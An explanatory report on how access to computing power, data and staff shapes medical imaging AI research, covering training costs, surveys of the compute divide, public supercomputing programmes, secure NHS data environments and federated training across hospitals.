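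Korir and colleagues expected better results for internet access, given how much African research networks have invested in it. They suggest that the main problem is often the last stretch, within and around the institution, where old equipment layouts, firewalls and rationed bandwidth slow the connection. The New York Times reports that Qhala, a Kenyan start-up, rents computing power outside Africa, and that its staff do much of their work in the morning, when most American programmers are asleep and data moves faster.

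The effect on medical research depends on the type of image. At 20 megabits per second, uploading 12,000 one-gigabyte slides would take 56 days, the same time as training Midnight-12k on eight H100s. Uploading 75,000 one-megabyte retinal photographs would take about eight hours. A pathology group could avoid the upload by using public slides, which a rented machine can download directly, but then the training data would not include the group's own patients.

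Money for hardware solves only part of the problem, because many of the institutions that Korir and colleagues surveyed had too few people who could manage GPU clusters and relied on improvised software. In Argentina, Nicolás Wolovick runs one of the country's most advanced AI computing centres from a converted room at the National University of Córdoba. He told The New York Times that top students regularly leave for the United States or Europe, where they can get GPUs.

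### Brazil and Mexico

Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* whether Brazil or Mexico could afford to train a large language model. They assumed a fixed amount of computation, comparable to that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the cost of buying enough H100 or A100 chips to finish in 90 or 150 days. Using H100s would cost $8 million to $14 million, and using A100s would cost $19 million to $32 million. Electricity would be less than 2% of the total in every case. All the estimates were below the researchers' ceiling of $52 million, which they based on a Mexican internet programme.

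The conclusion that newer chips are the key to affordability depends on an assumption that favors the H100. The comparison uses the H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic but the A100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which makes the H100 more than six times as fast. With 16-bit arithmetic on both, the H100 is 3.2 times as fast. The H100 versions would then need about twice as many chips as estimated, and most of their price advantage would disappear.

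The cost estimates for Brazil also look too low. Malagon and colleagues write that a 16% import duty adds millions of dollars there, yet their results for Brazil and Mexico are almost identical. Adding the duty would raise Brazil's range for H100s to about $10 million to $16 million. Their totals also leave out staff and buildings. Even so, every version would stay below the $52 million ceiling after correcting for both the chip speeds and the duty.

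The study concerns language models, and medical imaging needs much less computing power. The cheapest version has a hardware budget of $8.3 million, enough for about 190 H100s at the prices Malagon and colleagues use. A cluster of that size could repeat Midnight-12k's training in under three days and DINOv3's final run in two weeks. If the government let medical researchers use a share of such a cluster, no hospital in either country would need to buy its own.

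## Whether access to computing power decides which questions are studied

Unequal access to computing power matters to patients if it changes what researchers study. The argument that it does runs as follows:

1. A few companies have far more computing power than universities and hospitals.
2. Researchers choose questions they can afford to study.
3. Expensive questions therefore go unanswered unless a company wants the answer, and few outsiders can check the models that companies build.

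Ownership of the chips is well documented, but its effect on research is harder to show because researchers seldom report the studies they decided not to do.

### The compute-divide argument

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined the quarter of 650 notable models that used the most computing power for their time. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, industry-only teams produced about 81%. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, industry built 16 on its own and universities built one.

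They also asked whether academics had left the fields that need the most computing. They searched the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers from 2012 to 2021 for words such as "GPU" and "large-scale". In fields where these words became 10% more common, the share of papers by academics alone fell by 1.73%. In language processing, it fell by 2.43%.

A falling share doesn't prove that academics left, because they may have published as many papers as before while companies published more. The word count is also crude, since the list includes "deeper", "months" and "expensive", although Besiroglu and colleagues report that other reasonable lists give similar results. They also accept that cost is only one explanation. Academics look for new ideas, which may need little computing, while a company can profit from a small improvement to a method that everyone already uses.

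Separate evidence supports the argument about checking models. Besiroglu and colleagues looked at 94 papers that presented new models at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Teams made up entirely of academics released their code about 81% of the time, and the fitted trend implies a rate of about 49% for teams entirely from industry. If companies build most of the large models, outsiders will have less to examine. Besiroglu and colleagues add that academics can criticise a product without risking their jobs and have more reason to publish a model's weaknesses.

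Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argue that companies now steer basic research as well as its applications because they lead in computing, data and staff. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* draws on their 2023 analysis. Across 20 benchmarks, companies working alone or with a university had the leading model 26% of the time in 2013 and 90% of the time in 2022. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being "priced out".

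Model size, one of their measures, probably misstates the gap in computing. On ImageNet, industry models in 2021 were on average 29 times larger than academic ones, but a model's size is a poor guide to how much computing it used, as the comparison between MetaCLIP and DINOv3 showed.

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson worry most that companies will neglect work that serves the public but earns little. Brookings cites research from 2020 which found that AI researchers in companies do less work on health care. This concern is weaker for medical imaging today, since Microsoft, Paige, Bioptimus and Kaiko.AI have all trained or helped to train leading models. It applies more to the choice of disease, because a company that sells pathology software has more reason to study common cancers in rich countries than infections in countries with small health budgets.

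Hardware can also shape research by favoring some methods over others. Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. This would happen even if every hospital had unlimited GPUs, because some methods would still run faster on them than others.

The two problems can make each other worse. Hooker warns that as chips become more specialised, it costs more to try ideas that don't suit them, and a group with few GPU hours is least able to run a slow method. Pathology may offer an example. Slides cut into tiles fit in the memory of current GPUs, so researchers have put much of their effort into better ways of combining tiles. A method that processed the whole slide at once might work better, but this is hard to test on hardware that can't easily run such a method.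 A hardware lottery is hard to prove because no one can observe the research that different chips would have encouraged.

### What researchers say holds them back

Many AI researchers name other obstacles before computing power. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of AI researchers in the United States in mid-2022. Of the 533 responses, 410 were complete, and two-thirds of those came from people who worked in universities.

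| Question | Computing | Data | Skills or staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to the respondent's most significant project | 52% | 51% | 90% |
| First spending priority if the project's budget doubled | about 20% | about 20% | 52% |

Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of computing power. Academics and industry researchers reported similar numbers of GPU hours for their most demanding project, and similar concern about the future. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have used slower chips, so similar GPU hours may not mean similar computing power.

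In the previous two years, 76% of respondents to the same survey had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little computing power, and 57% had rejected a project for that reason at least once.

An earlier survey produced almost the same figure. In July 2021, Lee, Puerto and colleagues surveyed 312 NLP researchers for *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023). Over the previous year, 57.4% had been unable to run experiments important to a project because they lacked computing power. The survey found no statistically significant gap between universities and industry, but a very large one between individuals. Fifteen respondents had about 86% of all reported GPUs, while 62% had fewer than eight each. Students had the most trouble reproducing earlier results.

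These findings are compatible, because a lack of computing power can obstruct most researchers some of the time without being the greatest obstacle for most of them. Gelles and colleagues' results give a better idea of its relative importance, because they asked respondents to weigh computing against other needs, while Lee and colleagues asked mainly about computing.

Gelles and colleagues' survey is the strongest evidence against the compute-divide argument, but fewer than 2% of the roughly 31,000 people on its contact list responded, and they may not resemble the rest. The survey also took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Papers on foundation models made up about 2% of those at leading conferences that year and 35% in 2024. Gelles and colleagues accept that access to computing power limits work on large foundation models and argue that this affects a small minority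 of researchers, but that minority has probably grown since the survey.

Their survey also covered AI researchers, not people who apply AI in fields such as medicine. Hospital teams may have an even greater shortage of programmers than computer science departments do, and if so, free GPU time would help them less.

### GPUs, acceptance and citations

In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the computing resources that published researchers had used. They identified 5,889 papers about foundation models among 34,828 accepted at eight computer science conferences from 2022 to 2024. They used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to extract hardware details from each paper, and also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers.

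The median paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. Papers about pretraining used significantly more GPUs than papers about adapting or running models, but only 13% of the papers were mainly about pretraining. Hao and colleagues found no other significant difference, whether they grouped the papers by field, method or type of employer.

A small server is therefore enough for most published research on foundation models, including much of the work on adapting them. This is encouraging for a hospital group that wants to adapt a released model, but it is little evidence of whether the group could have built one.

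Hao and colleagues also found that papers with more computing behind them received more citations. The link was modest for the number of GPUs and stronger for their combined speed. Several things other than a direct effect of computing could produce it:

- Well-known institutions have more GPUs, and their papers attract attention for other reasons, such as the reputation of their staff.
- A paper that releases a pretrained model collects a citation from many of the people who use it. Pretraining needs more GPUs, so papers of this kind raise the correlation even if extra GPUs would do nothing for a paper that tests existing models.
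- Success can bring computing, because researchers with highly cited work find it easier to win grants and company partners.

The evidence linking GPUs to paper acceptance is weaker. In their introduction, Hao and colleagues link more GPUs to higher acceptance rates at all eight conferences, and they also report a correlation with acceptance on their project page, *Chasing Compute*. But of the eight, only ICLR publishes the papers it rejects, so nobody can tell whether accepted papers at the other seven used more GPUs than rejected ones. At ICLR, rejected papers used somewhat fewer GPUs on average, but Hao and colleagues describe the two distributions as very similar. Their abstract mentions citations and national funding but not acceptance.

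Access to computing could still affect whether a paper is accepted, through what reviewers demand. One of Gelles and colleagues' respondents complained that reviewers often reject papers for having too few experiments when the researchers lacked the computing to run more. COLM, a conference on language models, asks reviewers to remember that most researchers don't have large-scale computing. In its guidelines, it accepts that some small-scale results will fail at larger scale and asks reviewers to take that risk.

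None of this applies directly to medicine. About 86% of the papers in Hao and colleagues' sample concerned language and only 6% images. The sample also contains no medical journals, where much of the research on medical models appears. *Nature Communications* published RETFound-Green, for example. A medical reviewer is likely to care more about how many patients and hospitals a study included than how many GPUs it used.

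### Why the GPU figures are incomplete

Hao and colleagues found the number of GPUs in only 16.5% of papers and the type in about 24%. The median of four GPUs comes from that 16.5%, and it would be too low if the heaviest users were the least likely to report how many they used.

The language model missed some of the figures that papers did report. When two researchers read the 312 papers from the survey themselves, they found the number of GPUs in 172, while GPT-4o mini had found it in only 116. If it missed the same share across the whole collection, about three-quarters of all papers still didn't give the number.

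Published figures are often too low as well. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the published number of GPUs with the number the first author gave them. The first author reported using more GPUs than the paper listed in 46% of cases, the same number in 39% and fewer in 15%. Some respondents said the extra GPUs had run experiments left out of the paper. Unreported runs also make the total cost of medical models hard to estimate.

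Rules requiring authors to describe their computing seem to help, since papers at conferences with such rules gave hardware details more often. NeurIPS also asks whether the whole project, including failed experiments, needed more computing than the paper reports. A medical journal could easily ask the same question. It could also ask for the type of chip and the total GPU hours, because four GPUs running for six months do far more computing than four running for a day.

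### Studies that nobody ran

Surveys of published researchers can miss the people most affected by a shortage of computing. Hao and colleagues accepted only authors who had made a finished paper public. Gelles and colleagues drew most of their contact list from people who had published in leading journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. Neither survey would include a student who gave up on an expensive idea and left the field.

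Suppose researchers have 100 ideas for projects, of which 60 need four GPUs and 40 need at least 64. They finish and publish 50 of the four-GPU projects and only five of the larger ones. The median published project would have used four GPUs, and a survey of the papers' authors would find that 91% had needed only four. But researchers would have completed 83% of the four-GPU projects and 13% of the larger ones.

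Gelles and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking about projects that respondents had rejected or abandoned, but this misses ideas that people never seriously considered because everyone in the department knew the cost. Researchers also learn not to think about studies that need records they will never see, so it isn't clear that including such projects would change the ranking of computing and data.

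One respondent would have liked more computing power but was "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and said there were several lifetimes' worth of them. This supports the claim that researchers pick questions they can study with the computing power they have. It also shows why they may not feel the loss, since an individual can spend a full career on such questions. The field still loses something if everyone avoids the same questions because they need more computing power.

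Khandelwal and colleagues use CLIP, a 2021 model that learns to match images with captions, as an example of how limited access to computing can harm research. CLIP performed far better than earlier models, and researchers credited its training objective. Controlled experiments later showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues put the delay at three years, although the two papers they cite appeared in 2021 and 2023. They argue that academics with more computing could have run such experiments sooner, and that the field settled on one approach too early. Developers of medical models such as CONCH also train on pairs of images and text, so a mistake about why CLIP worked could have affected their choices.

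In the same survey of 50 academics, only 17% pretrained models with fewer than a billion parameters, while 70% to 80% used their GPUs for fine-tuning, running models or training small ones. Most wanted to run more expensive experiments. Pretraining a model of RETFound's size is technically possible for many academics, but few do it.

Some academics get more computing power by working with companies. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, notes that joint projects and student internships give some researchers access to the internal clusters of Google, Meta and NVIDIA. However, companies are unlikely to lend their GPUs to projects they have no interest in.

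### What limits particular medical studies

A shortage of patients usually limits research on rare diseases more than a shortage of GPUs does. The largest run in the chest X-ray study by Microsoft and Mayo Clinic was cheap, but it needed 3.5 million X-rays. About 0.35% of the X-rays showed swollen lymph nodes, so 30,000 X-rays would include roughly 105 examples and 3.5 million would include about 12,000. A disease that affects one patient in 100,000 would appear in only about 35 of the 3.5 million.

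Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that governments should provide computing for models of neglected tropical diseases, which offer companies little profit. Many people have these diseases, but researchers lack digital images, specialists to label the images, and money. Free GPU time would help once someone had collected the images.

Computing power does limit the questions researchers can ask about three-dimensional scans. A cubic scan as wide as a retinal photograph has 14 times as many pieces to process. A group could repeat RETFound's training with as many cubic scans as RETFound had photographs, and as many passes through them. If computing time rose only in proportion to the number of pieces, this would take about 37,600 A100 hours and cost $47,000. Four A100s would need more than a year. The true cost could be much higher because the network compares every piece with every other, but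 developers can reduce it by using larger pieces or fewer passes.

Developers who use flat slices avoid this expense, but they also change the question they are studying. RETFound's second version can't detect damage that lies entirely outside the middle slice of a retinal scan, however many patients the developers include. A group with more computing power could test how much diagnostic information the other slices add.

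In *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues (2025) searched for medical collections with at least 10,000 images. Most came from rich countries, and they found no large ones from Africa.

More GPUs in London or Boston would not fill this gap, nor would GPUs in Nairobi without images to train on. Cheaper training may help indirectly. Engelmann and Bernabeu point out that if a method needs fewer than 100,000 photographs, developers can realistically collect a balanced set from many countries, with a deliberate mix of ethnic groups, sexes and diseases. Developers who need a million photographs have to take whatever a large hospital already has.

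Independently repeating someone else's pretraining requires their images and enough computing power. The table shows which is the greater obstacle for a university group with one GPU server. The costs are based on the same rental prices as before and cover only the final run.

| Study | Rental cost | Images | Greater obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat RETFound | $3,400 | 904,170 photographs, mostly from Moorfields records | Data |
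| Repeat Mayo's largest X-ray run | $3,300 | 3.5 million X-rays from Mayo patients | Data |
| Repeat Prov-GigaPath's tile encoder | Probably $24,000 to $97,000 | 171,189 slides from Providence | Data |
| Repeat Midnight-12k | $26,900 | 12,000 public slides | Computing |
| Repeat DINOv3's final run | $153,600 | 1.7 billion images, mostly from Instagram | Both |

Even with unlimited GPUs, a group couldn't repeat the work on three of the four medical models without access to patient records. The exception is Midnight-12k, whose approach Sophont reproduced with OpenMidnight. But Sophont is a company that used donated computing, so this isn't evidence that university departments can routinely repeat such work.

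**Bias audits.** Checking whether a released model works equally well for different groups of patients takes very little computing. In their preprint, Engelmann and Bernabeu measured RETFound's speed at six photographs a second, so 10,000 photographs would take less than half an hour. Finding images with the necessary patient information is difficult. Of the ten largest collections that Queiroz and colleagues list, only The Cancer Genome Atlas records age, race and sex. Two well-known American sets of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, also record all three. The two largest sets of brain MRI scans record none of them, so an auditor can't use them to compare groups.

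Finding the cause of a bias is much harder and more expensive than measuring it. RETFound's training data came mostly from British patients, and a researcher might suspect that this makes it less accurate elsewhere. To test this directly, the researcher would pretrain the network at least twice, with a different mix of patients each time, and compare the results. Two runs of RETFound's length would cost about $6,700, and the researcher would also need several hundred thousand photographs from other countries.

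Some obstacles come from software rather than from computing power or data. Engelmann and Bernabeu could not use RETFound in a Scottish "safe haven", a secure system for analysing health records, because the model required an old version of the Python programming language. The IT team considered that version a security risk and would not install it.

### Separating computing from data and money

RETFound-Green provides the clearest medical example of an experiment that researchers wanted to run but couldn't. The obvious next step was to train a model with the new method using as much computing power as RETFound had used, but Engelmann and Bernabeu did not have that much.

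The computing they lacked was modest. Matching RETFound's 112 A100 days would have taken about four and a half months on a gaming card like theirs, or cost about $3,400 in rented computing time. Many research grants are far larger, but researchers can spend the money only on what the grant allows, and most of the academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had no budget for cloud computing. For such a group, the barrier may be the lack of a few thousand dollars in flexible funding, and a national supercomputer would be only one way to remove it.

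Data would have limited the experiment too. DERETFound's developers used only about twice as many public photographs as RETFound-Green's did. Engelmann and Bernabeu would probably have needed hospital records to train on as many images as RETFound's developers did. With more computing power alone, they could have tested a larger network or longer training, but not the full effect of scale.

The effects of computing and data are hard to separate because money pays for both. A wealthy hospital can buy GPUs, digitise its slides and employ people to prepare them. If it then publishes more on rare cancers than a poor hospital does, the difference can't be attributed to the GPUs. Hao and colleagues' link between computing and national funding has the same problem, because countries that spend more on research get both more GPUs and more researchers.

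A better test would vary access to computing power while keeping other factors the same. Many national computing services have too little computing time for everyone who applies. According to Brookings, Canada's could meet only 20% of academic demand for GPUs in recent years. A study could compare groups that narrowly won an allocation with groups that narrowly missed one, since the two should have similar staff and data. If the winners then studied more three-dimensional scans or trained more models from random weights, that would be good evidence that computing power had affected their choice of questions. The study would need to record what each group planned to do as well as what it published.

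On current evidence, access to computing power most affects medical AI research that involves pretraining, three-dimensional images or experiments to explain why a model works. It has less effect on adapting and auditing released models, which depend more on data and staff. This is consistent with Gelles and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, in which the respondents who used the most computing were also the most worried about having enough.

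### The case for scarcity

A shortage of computing power may also push researchers towards work that medicine needs. A group that can't afford to train a large model might find a cheaper method, test models that others have released, or check whether a diagnosis helps patients. Many pathology encoders already have nearly identical scores, so another one might be less useful than a careful trial of an existing one.

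Some evidence suggests that academics turn to studying existing models when they cannot train their own. Google released the language model BERT in 2018. Besiroglu and colleagues counted 20 NeurIPS papers that studied BERT or its close relatives in 2019, and 65 in 2021. Many academics who could not have trained BERT could still investigate what it had learned. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 57% of respondents used their GPUs to analyse models.

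Efficient methods also help people other than their inventors. Engelmann and Bernabeu calculate that on a very slow connection (128 kilobits per second), RETFound in its original form would take two days and 15 hours to download, while RETFound-Green would take an hour and a half. RETFound-Green also produces embeddings 2.7 times as fast, so a clinic with an old computer could use it more easily.

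But companies with ample computing power also develop efficient methods. Meta and Microsoft own enormous numbers of GPUs, and both have distilled large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Some of the cheapest academic models also depend on expensive ones. RETFound-Green could not have existed in the same form without DINOv2, which nobody would have produced without a lot of computing power.

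Academics who study released models are also limited to what the developers chose to release. They can measure how BERT or DINOv3 behaves, but they can't easily find out how it would have behaved with different training data. If a company withholds a model's weights, academics may not be able to examine the model at all.

The claim about clinical validation has the least support. Hao and colleagues sorted papers into algorithms, datasets, empirical studies and software tools, and these categories don't show how many papers involved patients. Low cost has not automatically led to clinical testing for models such as OpenMidnight either. Validation also needs scarce resources of its own. A study as large as Mulliqi and colleagues' prostate comparison requires people to obtain the slides, grade them and arrange permission to use them. A department short of GPUs is often also short of the people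 and hospital partners for that work.

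## Public computers, pooled data and released models

A research group that can't pay for a training run may get free computing from a government. It can also pool images with other hospitals to build a collection none of them could assemble alone, or skip pretraining and adapt a model a company has released. A group with free computing still needs images, however, and one that adapts a released model can't choose that model's original training data.

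### Free time on public computers

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. It matches researchers with GPUs, data and software from public computing centres and companies. Government Executive (2026) reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 and is now becoming a permanent part of the NSF's infrastructure. The NSF counts more than 800 research projects and 25 private partners so far.

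The main step towards permanence is an award of $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run NAIRR's operations (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The money pays for coordination, a national website, training and user support, but not for GPUs, which have to come from existing public machines and donors. Congress has not yet passed a law establishing NAIRR, although MeriTalk reports that senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to do so.

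*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply. Researchers at a US organisation submit a proposal of under three pages, in which they calculate how many GPU hours they need. They hear back within three months. If accepted, they must use the time within 12 months and make the results openly available. One example project is training on large collections of medical images.

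The public machines on offer in January 2026 included 1,360 H100s and similar chips. Running continuously, they would take about nine months to supply the 9 million GPU hours that Meta used for the whole DINOv3 project. Some of them also serve other programmes. Companies donate computing time too, and the cloud company Voltage Park promised one million H100 hours, according to NSF. But donors can stop giving, and by January 2026 the offers from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA's cloud service were paused.

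In Europe, the public body EuroHPC buys supercomputers and shares out time on them. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists 19 AI Factories, which combine a supercomputer with training and technical help, and 13 smaller partner sites called Antennas. They were due to open gradually during 2026, with health among their priority sectors. EuroHPC also plans "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips and costing €4 billion to €5 billion. One gigafactory could supply DINOv3's 9 million GPU hours in under four days.

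European start-ups get access to public computers faster than European scientists. LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories* describes a "Fast Lane" that gives companies up to 50,000 GPU hours, with approval within four working days. University researchers apply through EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), which has a cut-off date about every two months and provides access up to a month later, so they may wait three months. High demand has also limited access to some machines. Researchers' allocations are generous, though. In the 2024 version of this call, Stylianou lists a fixed 32,000 node hours on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, which has four H100s per node, for a total of 128,000 GPU hours.

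The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists mainly of Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 GH200 chips, and Zenith in Cambridge. The government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* sets a target of expanding the programme's capacity to at least 20 times its size by 2030. New users can apply for 10,000 GPU hours, to use within three months, through the "Gateway" scheme described in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. For larger projects, the *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours per project, from a total of up to 8 million. Medical research was one of its six priorities. In both schemes, assessors sort applications into three tiers and can draw lots when a tier contains more good projects than the machines can serve.

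The table compares these allocations with the training runs priced earlier. It treats a GH200 hour as equivalent to an H100 hour and values both at $2.50.

| Allocation | GPU hours | Rental value | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway award | 10,000 | $25,000 | 15 runs of OpenMidnight, or most of one Midnight-12k run |
| MareNostrum 5, 2024 call | 128,000 | $320,000 | Two final runs of DINOv3 |
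| Voltage Park's whole donation | 1 million | $2.5 million | 16 final runs of DINOv3 |
| Largest UK open access award | 1.4 million | $3.5 million | 22 final runs of DINOv3, or 16% of the project |
| UK open access call, all projects together | 8 million | $20 million | 89% of the DINOv3 project |

RETFound's final run took 2,688 A100 hours. A Gateway award would cover that run more than three times even if its chips were no faster than A100s, and about nine times if they are 2.45 times as fast, as measured. A UK group that wins an award can therefore train a model of that size without paying for GPUs. A pathology group that wants 25,000 GPU hours needs too much for Gateway and too little for the open access call.

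Public bodies can also support a project the size of DINOv3. OpenEuroLLM (2025), a European language model project, received more than 10 million GPU hours on four EuroHPC machines. Isambard-AI could supply 9 million GPU hours in about ten weeks, but only if no one else used it. Around 1,000 projects used it in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*.

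A group with free GPU hours still has other costs. The UK schemes provide no cash, and at the $10,000 a month assumed earlier, three months of one person's work costs more than a Gateway award is worth. The open access call also scored applicants partly on their previous use of GPUs, and NAIRR's reviewers look for teams that have already worked at a similar scale. Gateway, which gives priority to first-time users, and NAIRR's three-month start-up scheme should help newcomers build a record.

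Public programmes do little for researchers in the poorest countries. NAIRR requires users to work through an organisation based in the United States, and AIRR projects must take place in the UK. Tunisia is the only African country on EuroHPC JU's list of those eligible for time on its older machines. A hospital in Nairobi would need a partner abroad to use these programmes.

In Japan, researchers usually pay to use supercomputers, but Oda notes that support programmes can cover most or all of the fees. Japan also has an unusual amount of data. Since 2017, the National Institute of Informatics has gathered more than 400 million medical images, including scans, slides and eye photographs. Oda argues that the country therefore has what it needs for a national medical model, but as of October 2025 nobody had built one suited to Japanese patients.

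### Patient data that can't leave

Medical researchers may win time on a public supercomputer but be unable to send their images to it. The National Health Service (NHS) in England is ending the practice of sending out copies of data that patients have not consented to share. Researchers instead log in to a secure data environment, also called a trusted research environment, where they analyse the data under supervision and staff check anything they take out. This lowers the risk of leaks but limits researchers to the environment's own computers. *The rise of new English Secure Data Environments* (Denholm, 2025) lists computing power first among the challenges for AI in these environments.

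Most regional NHS environments lack the GPUs that modern AI research needs, according to *NHS Secure Data Environments, University Compute Infrastructure, and the UK's International Competitiveness* (Hetherington and Abubakar, 2026). Where GPUs are available, they usually come bundled with commercial cloud services at four to ten times the price of university machines. If a university A100 hour costs $1.25, RETFound's final run would cost $13,400 to $33,600 in such an environment instead of $3,400. University College London published the briefing and would benefit if the NHS relied more on university computers, but the price gap is large enough to matter even if the briefing overstates it.

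Isambard-AI doesn't provide this protection by default. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* allow researchers to process sensitive material only if they apply adequate controls themselves. Some have done so, and the university reports Alzheimer's research there with AI trained on NHS data. A small hospital team probably lacks the security engineers to do the same.

The FRIDGE project aims to remove the problem by extending a secure environment into the supercomputer. DARE UK, which supports the project, describes a working prototype that sends a researcher's job from the secure environment to a sealed-off part of the supercomputer, then sends the results back. DARE UK's *AIRR-BRIDGE*, a 12-month follow-up with £487,300 of funding, will test the approach on heart scans, breast cancer slides and brain scans. Both projects planned to use the Cambridge supercomputer Dawn. UKRI replaced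 Dawn with Zenith in the Gateway scheme in October 2026, so the engineers may have to adapt their work to new hardware.

More GPUs won't help if the rules prevent researchers from moving models. UK LLC, which links long-running population studies to health records, doesn't allow pretrained models or weights into its secure environment, or any AI model out of it. If an image collection had the same rules, a group could not start from DINOv2 or RETFound. It would have to pretrain from random weights and could not share the resulting model.

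The ban on taking models out exists because a network can memorise parts of its training data, and someone with the weights may be able to recover them. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* sets a narrower rule. Researchers must assess whether a trained model could reproduce a participant's data or generate an equivalent. If it could, UK Biobank treats sharing the model as sharing the data and forbids it. A classifier that returns five probabilities should pass this test more easily than a model that generates retinal images.

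The United States is building similar protected systems. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy lead NAIRR Secure, a part of the pilot, according to NSF. OpenMined's *One Year In* mentions a team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that used it to develop models that write cancer reports. In June 2026 the San Diego centre opened a secure environment for restricted NIH data on a separate university cluster (Bruch, 2026, *SDSC System Launches Secure Environment for NIH Controlled Access Data Research*).

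Until such systems are common, public supercomputers will mostly suit medical projects that use public images. OpenMidnight's developers could have moved to one without a hospital's permission, but RETFound's developers would have needed it.

### Retinal images from 65 countries

The Global RETFound Consortium wants to train a successor to RETFound on more than 100 million retinal photographs, over 100 times as many as the original. Tham, Goh and colleagues (2025) set out the plan in *Building the world's first truly global medical foundation model*, a letter to *Nature Medicine*. By September 2025, more than 100 study groups in over 65 countries had agreed to take part, and the consortium aimed to include images from over 100 countries. Queiroz and colleagues had found no large African image collections, but the consortium's members include hospitals and universities in Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda,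 Ghana, Cameroon and Uganda.

A group that has GPUs can take part without sending out any photographs. It proceeds as follows:

1. The consortium sends the group a software package containing an image generator, such as Stable Diffusion.
2. The group fine-tunes the generator on its own photographs, along with information such as each patient's age group and diagnosis.
3. It sends the generator's new weights to a central site, with summary statistics about its patients.
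4. The central site uses the weights to produce synthetic photographs that match the group's real ones in overall make-up.
5. It adds these to images from other groups and pretrains the new model on the whole collection.

A group without GPUs or technical staff instead removes identifying details from its photographs and sends them to a secure cloud platform. The central site fine-tunes a generator for the group and can use both the real and the synthetic images. This lets poorly equipped hospitals contribute, but they give up more control over their data. If national law forbids the export of patient images, a hospital without a GPU may not be able to join at all, so whether a country's patients are represented in the model could depend on whether its hospitals have a gaming graphics card.

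Tham and colleagues overstate the protection when they write that sharing only the weights ensures robust privacy. Image generators can memorise training images, especially when the training set is small or contains many near-copies, and the pattern of blood vessels in a retina is distinctive enough to identify a person. Under UK Biobank's rule, a generator that could produce the equivalent of a participant's photograph would count as a copy of the data. The letter does not describe two safeguards the consortium could use. It could compare the synthetic images with the originals at each hospital and reject generators whose images are too similar, or it could add random noise during training, which limits what the generator can learn about any one patient but usually makes the images worse.

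Synthetic images also can't contain what the generator failed to learn. If a clinic has 5,000 photographs and three show a rare infection, the generator may make the infection look like a more common condition or leave it out. Tham and colleagues cite earlier studies in which synthetic images improved accuracy for under-represented groups and diseases. The plan will probably help most with common diseases in populations that were rare in RETFound's training data.

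The cost of the central training depends on how many times the network processes each photograph. At RETFound's speed, the same 800 passes through 100 million photographs would take about 297,000 A100 hours and cost $372,000. Eight passes would cost about $3,700, little more than the original run. Generating 50 million synthetic images at DERETFound's price would add about $170,000. A national computing programme could afford these sums. Moorfields Eye Hospital's *Quest to build the first medical AI foundation model* names the project's leaders as Moorfields, University College London, the National University of Singapore and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, but does not name the site that will do the training. Pretraining had not begun when Moorfields announced the project in September 2025.

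### Sending the model to the data

Federated learning is another way to train on images that stay in their hospitals. A central computer sends every hospital a copy of the same network. Each hospital trains its copy on its own images for a short time and sends back the changed weights. The central computer averages them, usually counting hospitals with more images more heavily, and sends out the result for another round. Training may take hundreds of rounds. In Global RETFound, by contrast, each hospital sends its generator's weights only once.

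All those exchanges take time on a slow connection. RETFound's encoder has 303 million weights, which occupy 1.2 gigabytes at four bytes each:

1.2 GB × 8 bits ÷ 20 megabits per second = about 8 minutes

Sending and receiving the weights therefore takes about 16 minutes a round, or 27 hours for 100 rounds. The same hospital could upload 75,000 photographs in about eight hours. After roughly 30 rounds, federated learning has moved more data than uploading the images would, so the reason to use it for retinal photographs is privacy rather than speed. Pathology slides are much larger. With 12,000 one-gigabyte slides and an encoder of 1.1 billion weights, the hospital would need more than 1,300 rounds to move more data than uploading the slides would.

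Developers can reduce the traffic by training longer between rounds, but then the hospitals' copies diverge and averaging them works less well. Developers can also leave most of the network unchanged. If the hospitals jointly train only a five-stage classifier on RETFound's embeddings, each transfer is about 20 kilobytes, which any working connection can carry.

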